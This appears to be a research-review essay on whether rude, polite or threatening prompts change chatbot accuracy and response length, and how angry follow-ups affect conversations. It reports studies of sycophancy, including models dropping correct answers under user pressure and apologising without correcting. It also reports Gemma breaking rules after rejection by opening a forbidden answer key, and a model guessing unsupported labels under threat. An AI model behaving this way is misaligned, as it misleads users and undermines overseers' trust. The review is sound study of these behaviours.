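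The main method of enforcement is ending the conversation, according to a reply on X by a member of Claude's developer team, cited by Sood. Anthropic introduced this ability in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Roth's *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'* reports that Anthropic said such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress". *Anthropic's Claude can now end 'persistently harmful or abusive' conversations* (2025) describes the ability as a last resort, for cases where a user keeps making harmful requests after Claude has refused and tried to redirect the conversation. The ended thread can't continue and stops supplying feedback data, but the user can start a new chat or edit an earlier message and try again.

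Press accounts disagree about whether abusive users can lose their accounts. NEWStalk 870 writes that abuse will be cause for a ban, while Sood points out that the wording doesn't explicitly mention bans. The clause on abuse specifies no penalties, but the policy's general terms allow Anthropic to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access if it suspects any violation. A ban is therefore possible but not automatic.

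Sood finds the rule interesting and does not oppose it, but asks why a chatbot should need protection when nobody can currently show that insults hurt it. 24 Канал says it is technically impossible to hurt a chatbot's feelings, and NEWStalk 870 says chatbots have feelings, but neither offers evidence.

Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, defends the rule by arguing that users will have a better experience and that contempt for chatbots could spread to how people treat each other, 葉 reports. Neither argument depends on whether Claude can suffer. The first is open to the same doubts as the comparison between profane and calm complaints. The second may be true, but messages to chatbots can't show how the same users speak to people.

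The rule could eventually change the tone of the data Anthropic collects, if some users restrain themselves or move to other products. It is too early to tell. Shao and colleagues' conversations date from April and May 2026, and Searchable's messages end in September, so both datasets predate the rule.

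## Do rude or threatening prompts make models more accurate?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the All-In podcast in 2025 that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*. He meant threats of physical violence, and MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* quotes him as adding that people used to threaten to kidnap the model.

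Brin gave no data. His remark followed a story from one of the hosts, who had asked Google's Gemini for the number of deaths per mile driven in Formula One racing. Gemini first replied that this would be hard to work out, then gave an estimate after the host said it could make its best guess. The host described his manner as "sassy", but he had also changed the request by accepting a rough estimate. As with the translator's column letter, the new information could explain the better answer even if the tone had no effect.

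To separate the two, researchers ask a model the same question in several tones and check its answers against an answer key. They have done this repeatedly since 2024, with conflicting results.

### Older models did worse when insulted

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight versions of the same instructions, from very polite to abusive, in English, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked the versions to confirm the order. Each version introduced multiple-choice exam questions, which in English came from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects.

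In English, GPT-3.5 answered 60.0% of the questions correctly with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest, which called the model a scumbag. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 scored 75.8% with the politest prompt and 76.5% with the rudest. Its best and worst scores both came from prompts in the middle of the scale, so there was no clear trend.

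Most of Llama 2's drop in accuracy came between the second-rudest prompt, where it still scored 51.3%, and the rudest. A curt command therefore did little harm compared with open abuse. The model may have refused many of the abusive prompts rather than answering them incorrectly. When models judged whether sentences were positive or negative in a separate part of the study, Llama 2 tended to refuse the rudest prompts. If it had also refused about half of the exam questions and answered the rest as well as usual, it would have scored about 28%.

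A result from an earlier stage of the same model fits this explanation. Before Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on example answers and human feedback, its score dropped only 3.5 points between the politest and rudest prompts. Models also usually learn to refuse requests during fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning accounts for most of the model's sensitivity to politeness.

In other languages, politer prompts didn't always get better results. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with the second-rudest version and worst with the rudest. In Chinese, it did almost as badly with the politest version as with the rudest. Yin and colleagues suggest that Chinese exam questions rarely use very polite language, so the politest prompts were unlike anything in the model's training data. GPT-4's scores varied by less than one point in Chinese and by 2.4 points in Japanese.

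### The 50-question test

The best-known evidence that rudeness improves accuracy comes from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). The researchers had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, then added a short phrase before each question to make it polite or rude. A very polite prompt might begin, "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one, "Hey gofer, figure this out." Neutral prompts had no added phrase. GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers ran the whole set ten times in each tone.

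Accuracy rose steadily as the prompts got ruder, from 80.8% to 84.8%. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test on the same 50 questions for a longer paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). The table shows GPT-4o's average score in both tests.

| Tone | Original test | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
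| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The original gap of four points amounts to two questions out of 50, yet the 2025 paper reports statistically significant differences between eight of the ten possible pairs of tones. It compares the ten scores from one tone with the ten from another, and those scores hardly varied because GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers in every run. The model got 40 or 41 questions right with very polite prompts and 41 to 43 with very rude ones. When scores vary this little, even a difference of one question looks reliable.

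But running the same 50 questions ten times measures only run-to-run noise. The repeats give a very precise estimate of the model's accuracy on those questions and little information about its accuracy on others. Users ask other questions, so the 50 have to represent all the questions of that kind that someone might ask.

The usual formula for the sampling error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With p at 0.82 and n at 50, the error is about 0.054. A new set of 50 similar questions would typically change the score by about five points, which is more than the gap between very polite and very rude prompts. Running the same questions more times would not reduce this error.

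Comparing two tones on the same questions can be more precise than looking at a single score, because a hard question is hard in both tones. The comparison depends on how many questions went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. For a net gain of two questions, the best case for rudeness is that two improved and none got worse. Even then, if each change was equally likely to go in either direction, both would favour the same tone half the time. If five questions improved and three got worse, the net gain would still be two, but the evidence would be even weaker.

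The rerun supports this, since the steady rise disappeared and only 0.4 points separated very rude prompts from very polite ones. The score for very rude prompts fell by 2.2 points between the two tests, as much as the largest difference between any two tones in the rerun. Dobariya and Kumar now describe GPT-4o's sensitivity to tone on these questions as weak or noisy. Very rude prompts still have a statistically significant advantage over neutral ones in their run-by-run test, but the difference is about one question.

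Two newer models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 97% on the same set in every tone. These scores suggest that ChatGPT's answer key was mostly right, but they are too high for any tone to improve them much.

### Threats on 570 questions

For a harder test, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They also added two extreme tones. In the flattering prompts, they told the model it was never wrong, and they began the threatening ones with lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives average scores for five of the seven tones.

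| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Compared with neutral prompts, threats lowered accuracy by 11 points for GPT-5-nano, nearly 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 2 for GPT-4o, but raised it by 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's accuracy even more than threats did, so hostility can't be the whole explanation. The flattering and threatening phrases were longer and stranger than the others, and a small model may do worse after any odd preamble.

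GPT-5-nano answered about 63 fewer questions correctly, a drop far too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only seven or eight. If the threat had corrected 15 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong, for example, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The paper reports the gain as significant, but its test again compares runs instead of questions.

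The Flash Lite results provide a check on this method. The model gave the same answers in all ten runs, so Dobariya and Kumar had to compare them question by question, which is the better way to judge whether a result would hold for new questions. In that comparison, the losses from threats, flattery and very rude prompts were significant. Polite prompts produced a gain of 2.1 points that was not significant, even though the paper counts a smaller gain as significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

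Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone changes how a model allocates its effort. In their explanation, which they call speculative, a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, while GPT-5-nano flags it as a possible attack and diverts effort to safety checks. They found that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones, but a slower answer could have many causes. Refusals might also account for some of GPT-5-nano's drop in accuracy, as they may have for Llama 2's.

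A later experiment weakens any explanation based on each model's character. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave the same four models 570 MMLU questions, but this time told them to reason step by step before answering. They also wrote new phrases of similar length for all seven tones, including neutral. The new threat was that the model's environment "will be wiped and permanently terminated" if it failed.

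GPT-5-nano no longer lost accuracy when threatened, scoring 86.9% with threats and 86.4% with neutral prompts. GPT-4o, which had lost two points to threats before, now gained almost one. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 1.6. Only Flash Lite lost accuracy both times, though its loss shrank from nearly seven points to just over one. The phrases and the way of answering both changed, so the results don't show which change mattered. But the effect of a threat evidently depends on its wording and on the rest of the instructions, so neither test supports a rule such as "threaten Gemini but not GPT".

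The new set-up also raised Flash Lite's score on neutral prompts from 70.9% to 88.3%, a larger change than any tone produced in either experiment. Step-by-step reasoning is the most likely cause of the improvement.

### Comparing question by question

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) avoided the main statistical problem of the 50-question test. They used 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects and took very polite and very rude phrases from the original *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout answered each question ten times for each tone. The researchers averaged the ten answers and treated each question as a single observation, so extra runs could not inflate the sample size.

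The study compared three pairs of tones across six subjects and three models, making 54 comparisons. Four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. With very rude prompts, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points lower in philosophy than with neutral ones, and Llama 4 Scout scored 3.2 points lower in philosophy and 1.9 lower in law. In the fourth significant comparison, GPT-4o mini scored lower in philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones.

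These effects are small, and a few could be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Llama 4 Scout, which still scored 1.9 points lower with rude prompts when Cai and colleagues pooled their three humanities subjects. Gemini showed no significant effect anywhere. Very rude prompts did not significantly improve any model's accuracy in any subject, so these results do not support the popular claim that rudeness helps.

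The best phrasing may also depend on the language. Mehta and colleagues tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish with a prompt collection called PLUM. Each request came in friendly, deferential, challenging, condescending and plainly commanding forms. One challenging prompt was "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it."

In Spanish, all five models scored highest with the challenging form. In Hindi, deferential prompts had the highest average score, 0.55 out of 1, though individual models differed. In English, plain commands averaged 0.63, while both polite forms and both rude forms averaged about 0.60. Mehta and colleagues attribute the pattern to cultural differences, such as the acceptance of direct speech in Spanish.

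That explanation is possible, but the scores don't measure accuracy. They average eight automatic measures of the text, including grammar, readability and how well one sentence follows from another. A fluent explanation of quantum entanglement that gets the physics wrong could score well. The study therefore supports the claim that phrasing affects how an answer reads more strongly than the claim that rude Spanish prompts improve accuracy.

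### Why an order can seem to work

A tone that has no effect on average accuracy can still make a large difference to accuracy on a particular question. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model received each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question".

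Across the whole set, the two wordings produced similar results in all but one of several comparisons, which favoured "please" for GPT-4o mini. The differences on individual questions could be large. GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another. Run-to-run noise can't explain gaps this large in 100 attempts. The differences largely cancelled out over 198 questions, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which wording would suit which question.

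This could mislead an attentive user. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 20% of the time after "please" and 80% of the time after an order. A user who asks politely, gets a wrong answer and then gives an order in a fresh chat will probably see the order succeed. Although the order did help with that question, the user would be wrong to expect the same from the next one.

Users can also see a benefit from rudeness where there is none. If a model gets a question right half the time regardless of wording, half of all second attempts will succeed. Someone who is polite on the first attempt and abusive on the second will therefore often see abuse "work", because they never make a polite second attempt to compare it with. Brin's impression of what models respond to may have come from experiences like these, although it could also have come from more systematic tests inside Google.

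### Emotions, rewards and requests for effort

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that adding angry text written by people to prompts changed a model's accuracy by about 0.1% on average. Of the emotions tested, the one with the largest effect changed accuracy by only around 2%. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), which covers six emotions, six benchmarks and three models, emotional opening lines also rarely changed accuracy much. The effects were larger but inconsistent on questions about people's intentions and beliefs, where a model might confuse the user's feelings with those in the question.

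Emotion seems to do more harm when the problem itself is written in emotional language. In *TEMPER* (2026), researchers rewrote math word problems this way without changing the mathematics. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points depending on the model and the set of problems, and even the largest of the 18 models lost 2 to 4 points. Rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language restored much of the lost accuracy, so the first rewrite probably hadn't damaged the problems.

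A request is harder to find inside a rant than when it is stated clearly after an insult. If the translator wrote a long complaint about her ruined evening and mentioned column B halfway through, the model would have to process more irrelevant text. The *TEMPER* results suggest that this could reduce accuracy, though they concern mathematical problems, not complaints to a chatbot.

Promises of rewards, like threats, are said to make models more accurate, and the evidence for them is also weak. In a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly. They were right 81.5% of the time when they had fictional money at stake and 79.1% when they did not. The pilot had only 18 runs in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

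A larger experiment promised models outcomes they appeared to prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

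Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt stressed how important the competition was and how necessary it was to perform well, the entry beat one written without this exhortation 76.8% of the time. The improvement was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, but less.

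Some of this gain may come from length. The exhortation made the incident reports about 66 words longer, for example, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. The judges' ratings of writing quality also don't measure accuracy. Still, the result suggests a problem with most tests of threats, which don't separate the hostility from the request to do well. "Get this right or I will destroy you" contains both, so if such a prompt ever helps, the request may be the reason. A fair test would compare the threat with the same request on its own.

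### Does tone change the length of an answer?

Tone could matter even when accuracy stays the same, because it can affect how much a model writes. Users have to read the output, and businesses often pay for it by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Kumar and Dobariya designed their step-by-step experiment mainly to measure how tone affects response length. The largest difference was in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which wrote an average of 2,195 tokens after polite prompts and 1,222 after neutral ones. The answers to polite prompts were therefore about 80% longer, though the paper reports the gap as 44.3% because it divides by the longer figure.

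Threats had no consistent effect on answer length. Compared with neutral prompts, they shortened GPT-4o's answers by 3% but lengthened GPT-5-nano's by 1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 18% and Flash Lite's by 31%. Prompts that were rude but not threatening produced the shortest answers from every model except Flash Lite.

The rude prompts may have shortened the answers through their instructions rather than their tone. The rude phrase told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately. The very rude one asked for no "useless commentary", and the threat demanded an instant answer. The polite phrase asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. A model that followed these instructions would write less for the rude and threatening prompts and more for the polite one, even if it ignored tone. The neutral phrase asked for a single letter, which may have shortened those answers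 too. All of these phrases also competed with the general instruction to reason step by step, and models may have differed in how they resolved the conflict.

The same problem affects the accuracy results. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both its shortest and least accurate answers to rude prompts. Flash Lite got 25 questions right with the neutral phrase but wrong with the rude one, and its scores imply that the reverse was true for only eight. In about 20 of the 25 cases, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. With the neutral phrase, it was more likely to check the options before finishing. A polite request to answer immediately might have lowered accuracy just as much.

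Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, found that GPT-4-Turbo gave longer answers to non-polite prompts. The model labelled real requests from WildChat as polite or non-polite, rewrote each in the other style with as few other changes as possible, and then answered both versions. Across 15,961 pairs, answers to the non-polite versions were about 14 tokens longer after adjusting for prompt length, a difference of about 3% on answers that averaged nearly 500 tokens.

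"Non-polite" in this study means only that a prompt lacks signs of courtesy. One pair is "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder" and the same request with "Can you please" in front. The non-polite version would probably count as blunt in Shao and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, as would most ordinary prompts. The finding therefore does not conflict with the result that "Do not waste my time" got a shorter answer, because the two experiments compare different things.

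The tasks also differ. WildChat users often ask for open-ended writing, which leaves the length largely up to the model, while Kumar and Dobariya's models were explaining their answers to exam questions. The models may also differ. Yin and colleagues found that summaries generally became shorter as English prompts became less polite, but that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote more again when the prompt was abusive. They suggest that polite language often accompanies long instructions in the training text and that hostile language accompanies long arguments. If so, length would not rise or fall steadily with politeness, and the result of comparing two levels of politeness would depend on which two the researchers chose.

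### Do these results apply to current models?

Nearly all of the accuracy tests put a stock phrase before a single exam question, with no earlier conversation. This isolates tone well, but in ordinary use an angry message tends to follow a failed answer, which the model can still see, and often contains a correction. Most of the models tested were also small or are now old. GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite are cheap versions built for speed, and their large swings in accuracy may not occur in stronger models. GPT-4 was already steadier than GPT-3.5 in 2024, but a comparison of two models can't establish how a model released in late 2026 will behave.

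Evidence on newer models is scarce. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) included a threat in a study of how Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna annotate, or label, texts. The models had to record a person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if the information was missing.

Some of the texts gave an ordinary person the name of a celebrity and left out all the relevant facts. A text might say only that someone with a film star's name had joined a community choir. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in the celebrity's occupation from memory, assigning it 17 percentage points more often than it did to a person with an invented name.

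Wang and Song then added a sentence warning that experts would check the labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project. This raised the rate of unsupported labels by 8.7 points, even though the warning penalised only low accuracy. Promising a bonus for specific labels raised the rate by 12.4 points, which is less surprising because the bonus rewarded the wrong behaviour.

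The threat was mild and businesslike, so the result may not carry over to insults or threats of violence. It does show a harm that the multiple-choice tests could not detect, because they had no "don't know" option and a model would have lost nothing by guessing more under pressure. In ordinary use, guessing can do harm. If the translator had threatened the chatbot before telling it where the dates were, the best reply would have been to ask her where they were, but a model under pressure to answer might have picked a column instead.

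## What does an angry follow-up do to the rest of the conversation?

An angry follow-up differs from a rude opening line because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply. When the translator types "WRONG AGAIN", the model also receives its own two faulty formulas. Unless she mentions column B, the only new information in her message about the spreadsheet is that the last formula failed.

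An angry follow-up could change the model's next answer in several ways. The model may treat the complaint as evidence of a mistake and look for it. It may repeat the mistake because the faulty answer is still in the conversation. It may abandon a correct answer, or its own writing may become emotional. A calm "that's still wrong" could have all of these effects too, so evidence that models respond badly to rejection doesn't show that anger is the cause.

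### How much does a complaint tell the model?

Users presumably complain more often about wrong answers than about right ones, so it makes sense for a model to reconsider its answer after a complaint. But this only helps if the model can find the mistake.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how one Qwen model and one Llama model respond to objections. The objections took four forms: simple disagreement, an emotional reaction, a claim of authority, and a claim that other people disagreed. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1% of the time. When the first answer was wrong, Qwen switched to the right one only 12.5% of the time and Llama 14.0% of the time.

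After objections like these, Qwen corrects 12.5% of its wrong answers but changes 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. The objections therefore raise its accuracy only if more than about 77% of the disputed answers are wrong. Real users may well be right that often, since they choose when to object, while the researchers objected to right and wrong answers alike.

A correction is more likely with some other models and wordings. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the most successful of three ways of asking for a repair corrected 62.1% of wrong answers to answerable questions. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that under repeated objections, models changed up to half of their wrong answers but only about a tenth of their right ones. This is encouraging, although a changed answer can still be wrong, as the translator's second formula was.

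### When do models abandon a correct answer?

Models seem much more likely to accept a user's wrong claim when it is hard to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with three turns of pressure, in 13 variants. The models almost never gave up facts that they could check in one step. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it, and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

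Models sometimes change correct answers to easy factual questions. In a sample conversation from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after the user claimed that most people disagreed. The researchers chose that conversation to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

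*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even a mild "Are you sure?" led models to change 4 to 11% of their answers. They changed 15 to 34% when the user firmly asserted something false.

Emotional pressure was not consistently more effective than other kinds of objection in these results. In the test of the two small models, the kind of objection that worked best on one was among the least effective on the other. A user who finds that anger makes one chatbot back down can't assume it will work on another.

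The translator's chatbot can't open her spreadsheet. If she misread the total and insisted that a correct formula was wrong, the chatbot couldn't check directly. Asking her for a few sample rows would be safer than rewriting the formula.

### Earlier mistakes stay in the conversation

A model's previous answer makes it more likely to give the same answer again. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave a model wrong advice about questions it had answered correctly. When the model could not see its earlier answer, the wrong advice alone led it to the wrong answer 27.6% of the time. Showing it the earlier answer and reasoning removed most of that effect. But this also led the model to keep wrong answers when the advice was right.

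*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a more mechanical form of the problem in small models that work as agents, calling other programs to complete a task. When a call failed, its text stayed in the transcript, and the models tended to repeat it exactly. An error message that named the correct setting made no measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong stopped the exact repeats. The translator's chatbot may be much larger than these models, but the finding suggests why a good correction can fail while the old mistake is still in the conversation.

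Models perform worse in long conversations even when the user isn't angry. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated users who gave incomplete instructions and supplied the rest over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. They became somewhat less capable and much less reliable, and they usually did not recover after a mistake.

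Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants. The translator's second formula fits that account, because the model filled a gap in her request with a wrong guess. The two explanations are compatible, because a wrong guess about what the user wants can cause the first failure, and the text of the failed answer can prolong the problem.

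Newer models still have this weakness, at least in programming. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the best models solved about 50% of coding tasks when they received all the requirements at once, but only 25 to 27% when a simulated user revealed them gradually.

In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the highest share of the 72 tasks solved by any coding agent rose from 31.9% after one turn to 81.9% by the eighth. This looks like the opposite of the *SWE-INTERACT* result because the two studies make different comparisons. *SWE-INTERACT* compares giving an agent all the requirements at once with giving them in pieces. *UserSWE* counts how many tasks an agent has solved after more attempts, with a simulated user who runs tests on the code after every turn and reports what still fails. Further turns can therefore help a lot if they bring new information, even though the same information might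 have helped more at the start.

The translator would do better to open a new chat and name column B in her first message, so that the model gets the full request without the failed formulas. Editing the old answer may also work. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that as conversations grew longer, models kept the correct parts of their work but became worse at applying new corrections. They did better when the user fixed the error directly in the earlier answer and let the model continue from there.

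### Rejection and the model's own style

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) is the best-known study of how repeated rejection affects a model's language. The researchers gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. Some tasks were factual questions or ordinary requests from WildChat. Others were unsolvable number puzzles, though at least one puzzle's prompt said a solution existed.

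Most of the rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." In one set of conversations, they were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic, such as "WRONG! This is pathetic."

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, strong distress 5 or 6, and a complete breakdown 9 or 10. Long or repeated attempts at the puzzle did not count unless the model also used emotional words. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the replies, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

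On the puzzles, the average frustration score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth. It scored at least 5, the researchers' threshold for high frustration, in over 70% of these eight-turn conversations. Google's Gemini models also wrote self-critical replies, but every non-Google model reached the threshold less than 1% of the time. The rejections in these conversations were all neutral, so Gemma's scores rose without any anger from the user.

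Soligo and colleagues then changed parts of the set-up to find the cause. When they replaced each rejection with "Okay" or "Continue", the average stayed at about 1.7, even though the puzzles were still impossible. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier answers behind a placeholder, the average rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. Both the rejections and Gemma's own increasingly unhappy replies therefore contributed to the rise.

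To reduce the behaviour, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They got calm replies by adding reassuring remarks to the prompts, then removed the remarks and paired each calm reply with a frustrated one. Training on 280 such pairs cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. The training worked less well once a spiral had started. When the researchers had the trained model continue an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

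These scores measure expressed frustration, and a model can write "I give up" without feeling anything. Signals inside Gemma that correspond to negative emotion words also weakened after the training. This suggests that the training changed more than Gemma's final wording, but it doesn't show that Gemma had feelings. The scores also don't measure accuracy, because an unsolvable puzzle has no correct answer.

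A later experiment on the same model comes closer to testing its behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations full of rejections with matched ones that had none. After four rejections of ordinary requests, Gemma's average frustration score was 4.58, against 0.33 in the matched conversations. A user in a personal crisis who rejected nothing raised it by only 0.58 points. This suggests Gemma reacts much more to rejection than to a user's distress, though distress differs from anger at the model. One neutral message brought the score back to nearly zero.

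Gemma also broke rules more often after the rejections. It did so in 65% of test situations after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages. Most of the increase came from opening an answer key it had been told not to read. It did not get worse at fixing errors in arithmetic solutions, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the change. Seeing only the emotional replies might have led a developer to wrongly expect accuracy to fall.

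Google's Gemma 4 seems much steadier than Gemma 3. In an informal test described in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 4's replies still became more frustrated with repeated rejection, but stayed far less frustrated than Gemma 3's. When they inserted frustrated replies into the conversation, Gemma 4 quickly returned to a calmer style, while Gemma 3 kept sounding frustrated.

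### Apologies without corrections

An angry user may be more likely to get an apology, but the model often apologizes without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 32.7% of replies to a user's disagreement contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those replies still maintained the original claim. Apologies were more common after strong challenges (42.4%) than after mild ones (22.5%).

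Apologies may also fail to calm the user. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M for hostile wording. The user's next message was hostile after 3.16% of replies with an apology and 1.66% of replies without one. The word search produced many false alarms, but a separate harassment classifier showed the same pattern.

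Apologies and anger may be linked only because a failing conversation produces both. Zeng and colleagues could only partly rule this out. The link weakened but did not disappear when they accounted for whether the user had already been hostile. In a sample of apologies they checked, more than half of the genuine ones came without a fix, which could annoy someone who has just asked for one. The conversations date from 2023, and many of the users were testing the models' limits, so the rates may not apply to current products.

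### Three replies to the same formula

Suppose the translator has just received her second formula, which looks for the dates in column A. She could respond in three ways.

| Follow-up | What it adds | Likely next reply |
|---|---|---|
| "You useless machine." | She is unhappy, probably with the formula | An apology, possibly with another guess |
| "That is wrong." | The formula fails for an unknown reason | Another guess, or a question about the sheet |
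| "The dates are in column B." | The reason for the failure | A formula that looks in column B |

An insult alone doesn't identify the problem or ask for another attempt. The missing request could matter. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models dropped their answer without giving another only 0.9% of the time with one objection, but 25 to 30% of the time with three rewordings that left out an explicit request to reconsider. Many of these replies addressed the wording of the objection instead of the question. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might explain that it had no friends. Similarly, a chatbot called a useless machine after making a spreadsheet error could respond to the insult instead of correcting the error.

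The reply "That is wrong" rules out the formula without identifying the error. If the sheet has six columns and the model correctly guesses that the column is wrong, five remain, and a random pick would be right one time in five. The model can do better by trying column B first, since people often put dates near the left edge, or with a clarifying question. But the error could instead be in the date format or the year, and then changing the column would make the formula worse.

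The third message states exactly which column contains the dates. It should usually work, although the old formula is still in the conversation and could interfere. "The dates are in column B, you useless machine" contains the same information, and the evidence gives no reason to expect it to do much worse.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test that varies only the tone of a follow-up after a real failure. The test of the two small models included emotional and simple objections, but these objections also differed in their arguments. Soligo and colleagues varied the tone of their rejections only on unsolvable puzzles. Wu and colleagues' simulated users vary in how clearly they describe a bug and whether they are right about its cause, but not in how polite they are.

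Two other studies come close to answering this question. *ESC* (2026) found that emotional feedback helped models correct their answers about images, and that some emotions worked better than others. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare this feedback with equally explicit feedback in a neutral tone. Mehta and colleagues gave models a new request after a polite or impolite conversation. In English, the average quality score across their five models was 0.63 after polite turns and 0.59 after impolite ones, while in Hindi and Spanish the difference was less than 0.01. The earlier turns did not involve a failure, and the scores do not measure accuracy.

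A suitable experiment would start with real wrong answers from models. For each one, researchers would randomly choose a calm or an insulting follow-up, and separately decide whether it included the correction. Every follow-up would ask for another attempt and be about the same length. Researchers would also include some correct answers, to test whether anger makes a model more likely to abandon them. They would follow each conversation for several more turns, because an insult might not make the next formula worse but still affect how the model handles the translator's later requests.

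## What happens to prompting habits when the model changes?

When the translator comes back in April, she names column B in her first message. That habit should still help after an upgrade, because even a better chatbot must be told where the dates are unless it can open the sheet. Other habits help only with certain models. Suppose she has also noticed that the chatbot tends to miss the last instruction in a long message, so she now writes it twice, the second time in capitals. If the company switches to a model that reads long messages reliably, the repetition is useless at best.

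A user may not find out whether her old prompting habits are still necessary with a new model. Companies often replace the model behind the same chat window, and a user who still writes an instruction twice never sees what would happen if she wrote it once. If she isn't sure which part of a changed prompt helped, keeping all of it also feels safer.

### An experiment with two image generators

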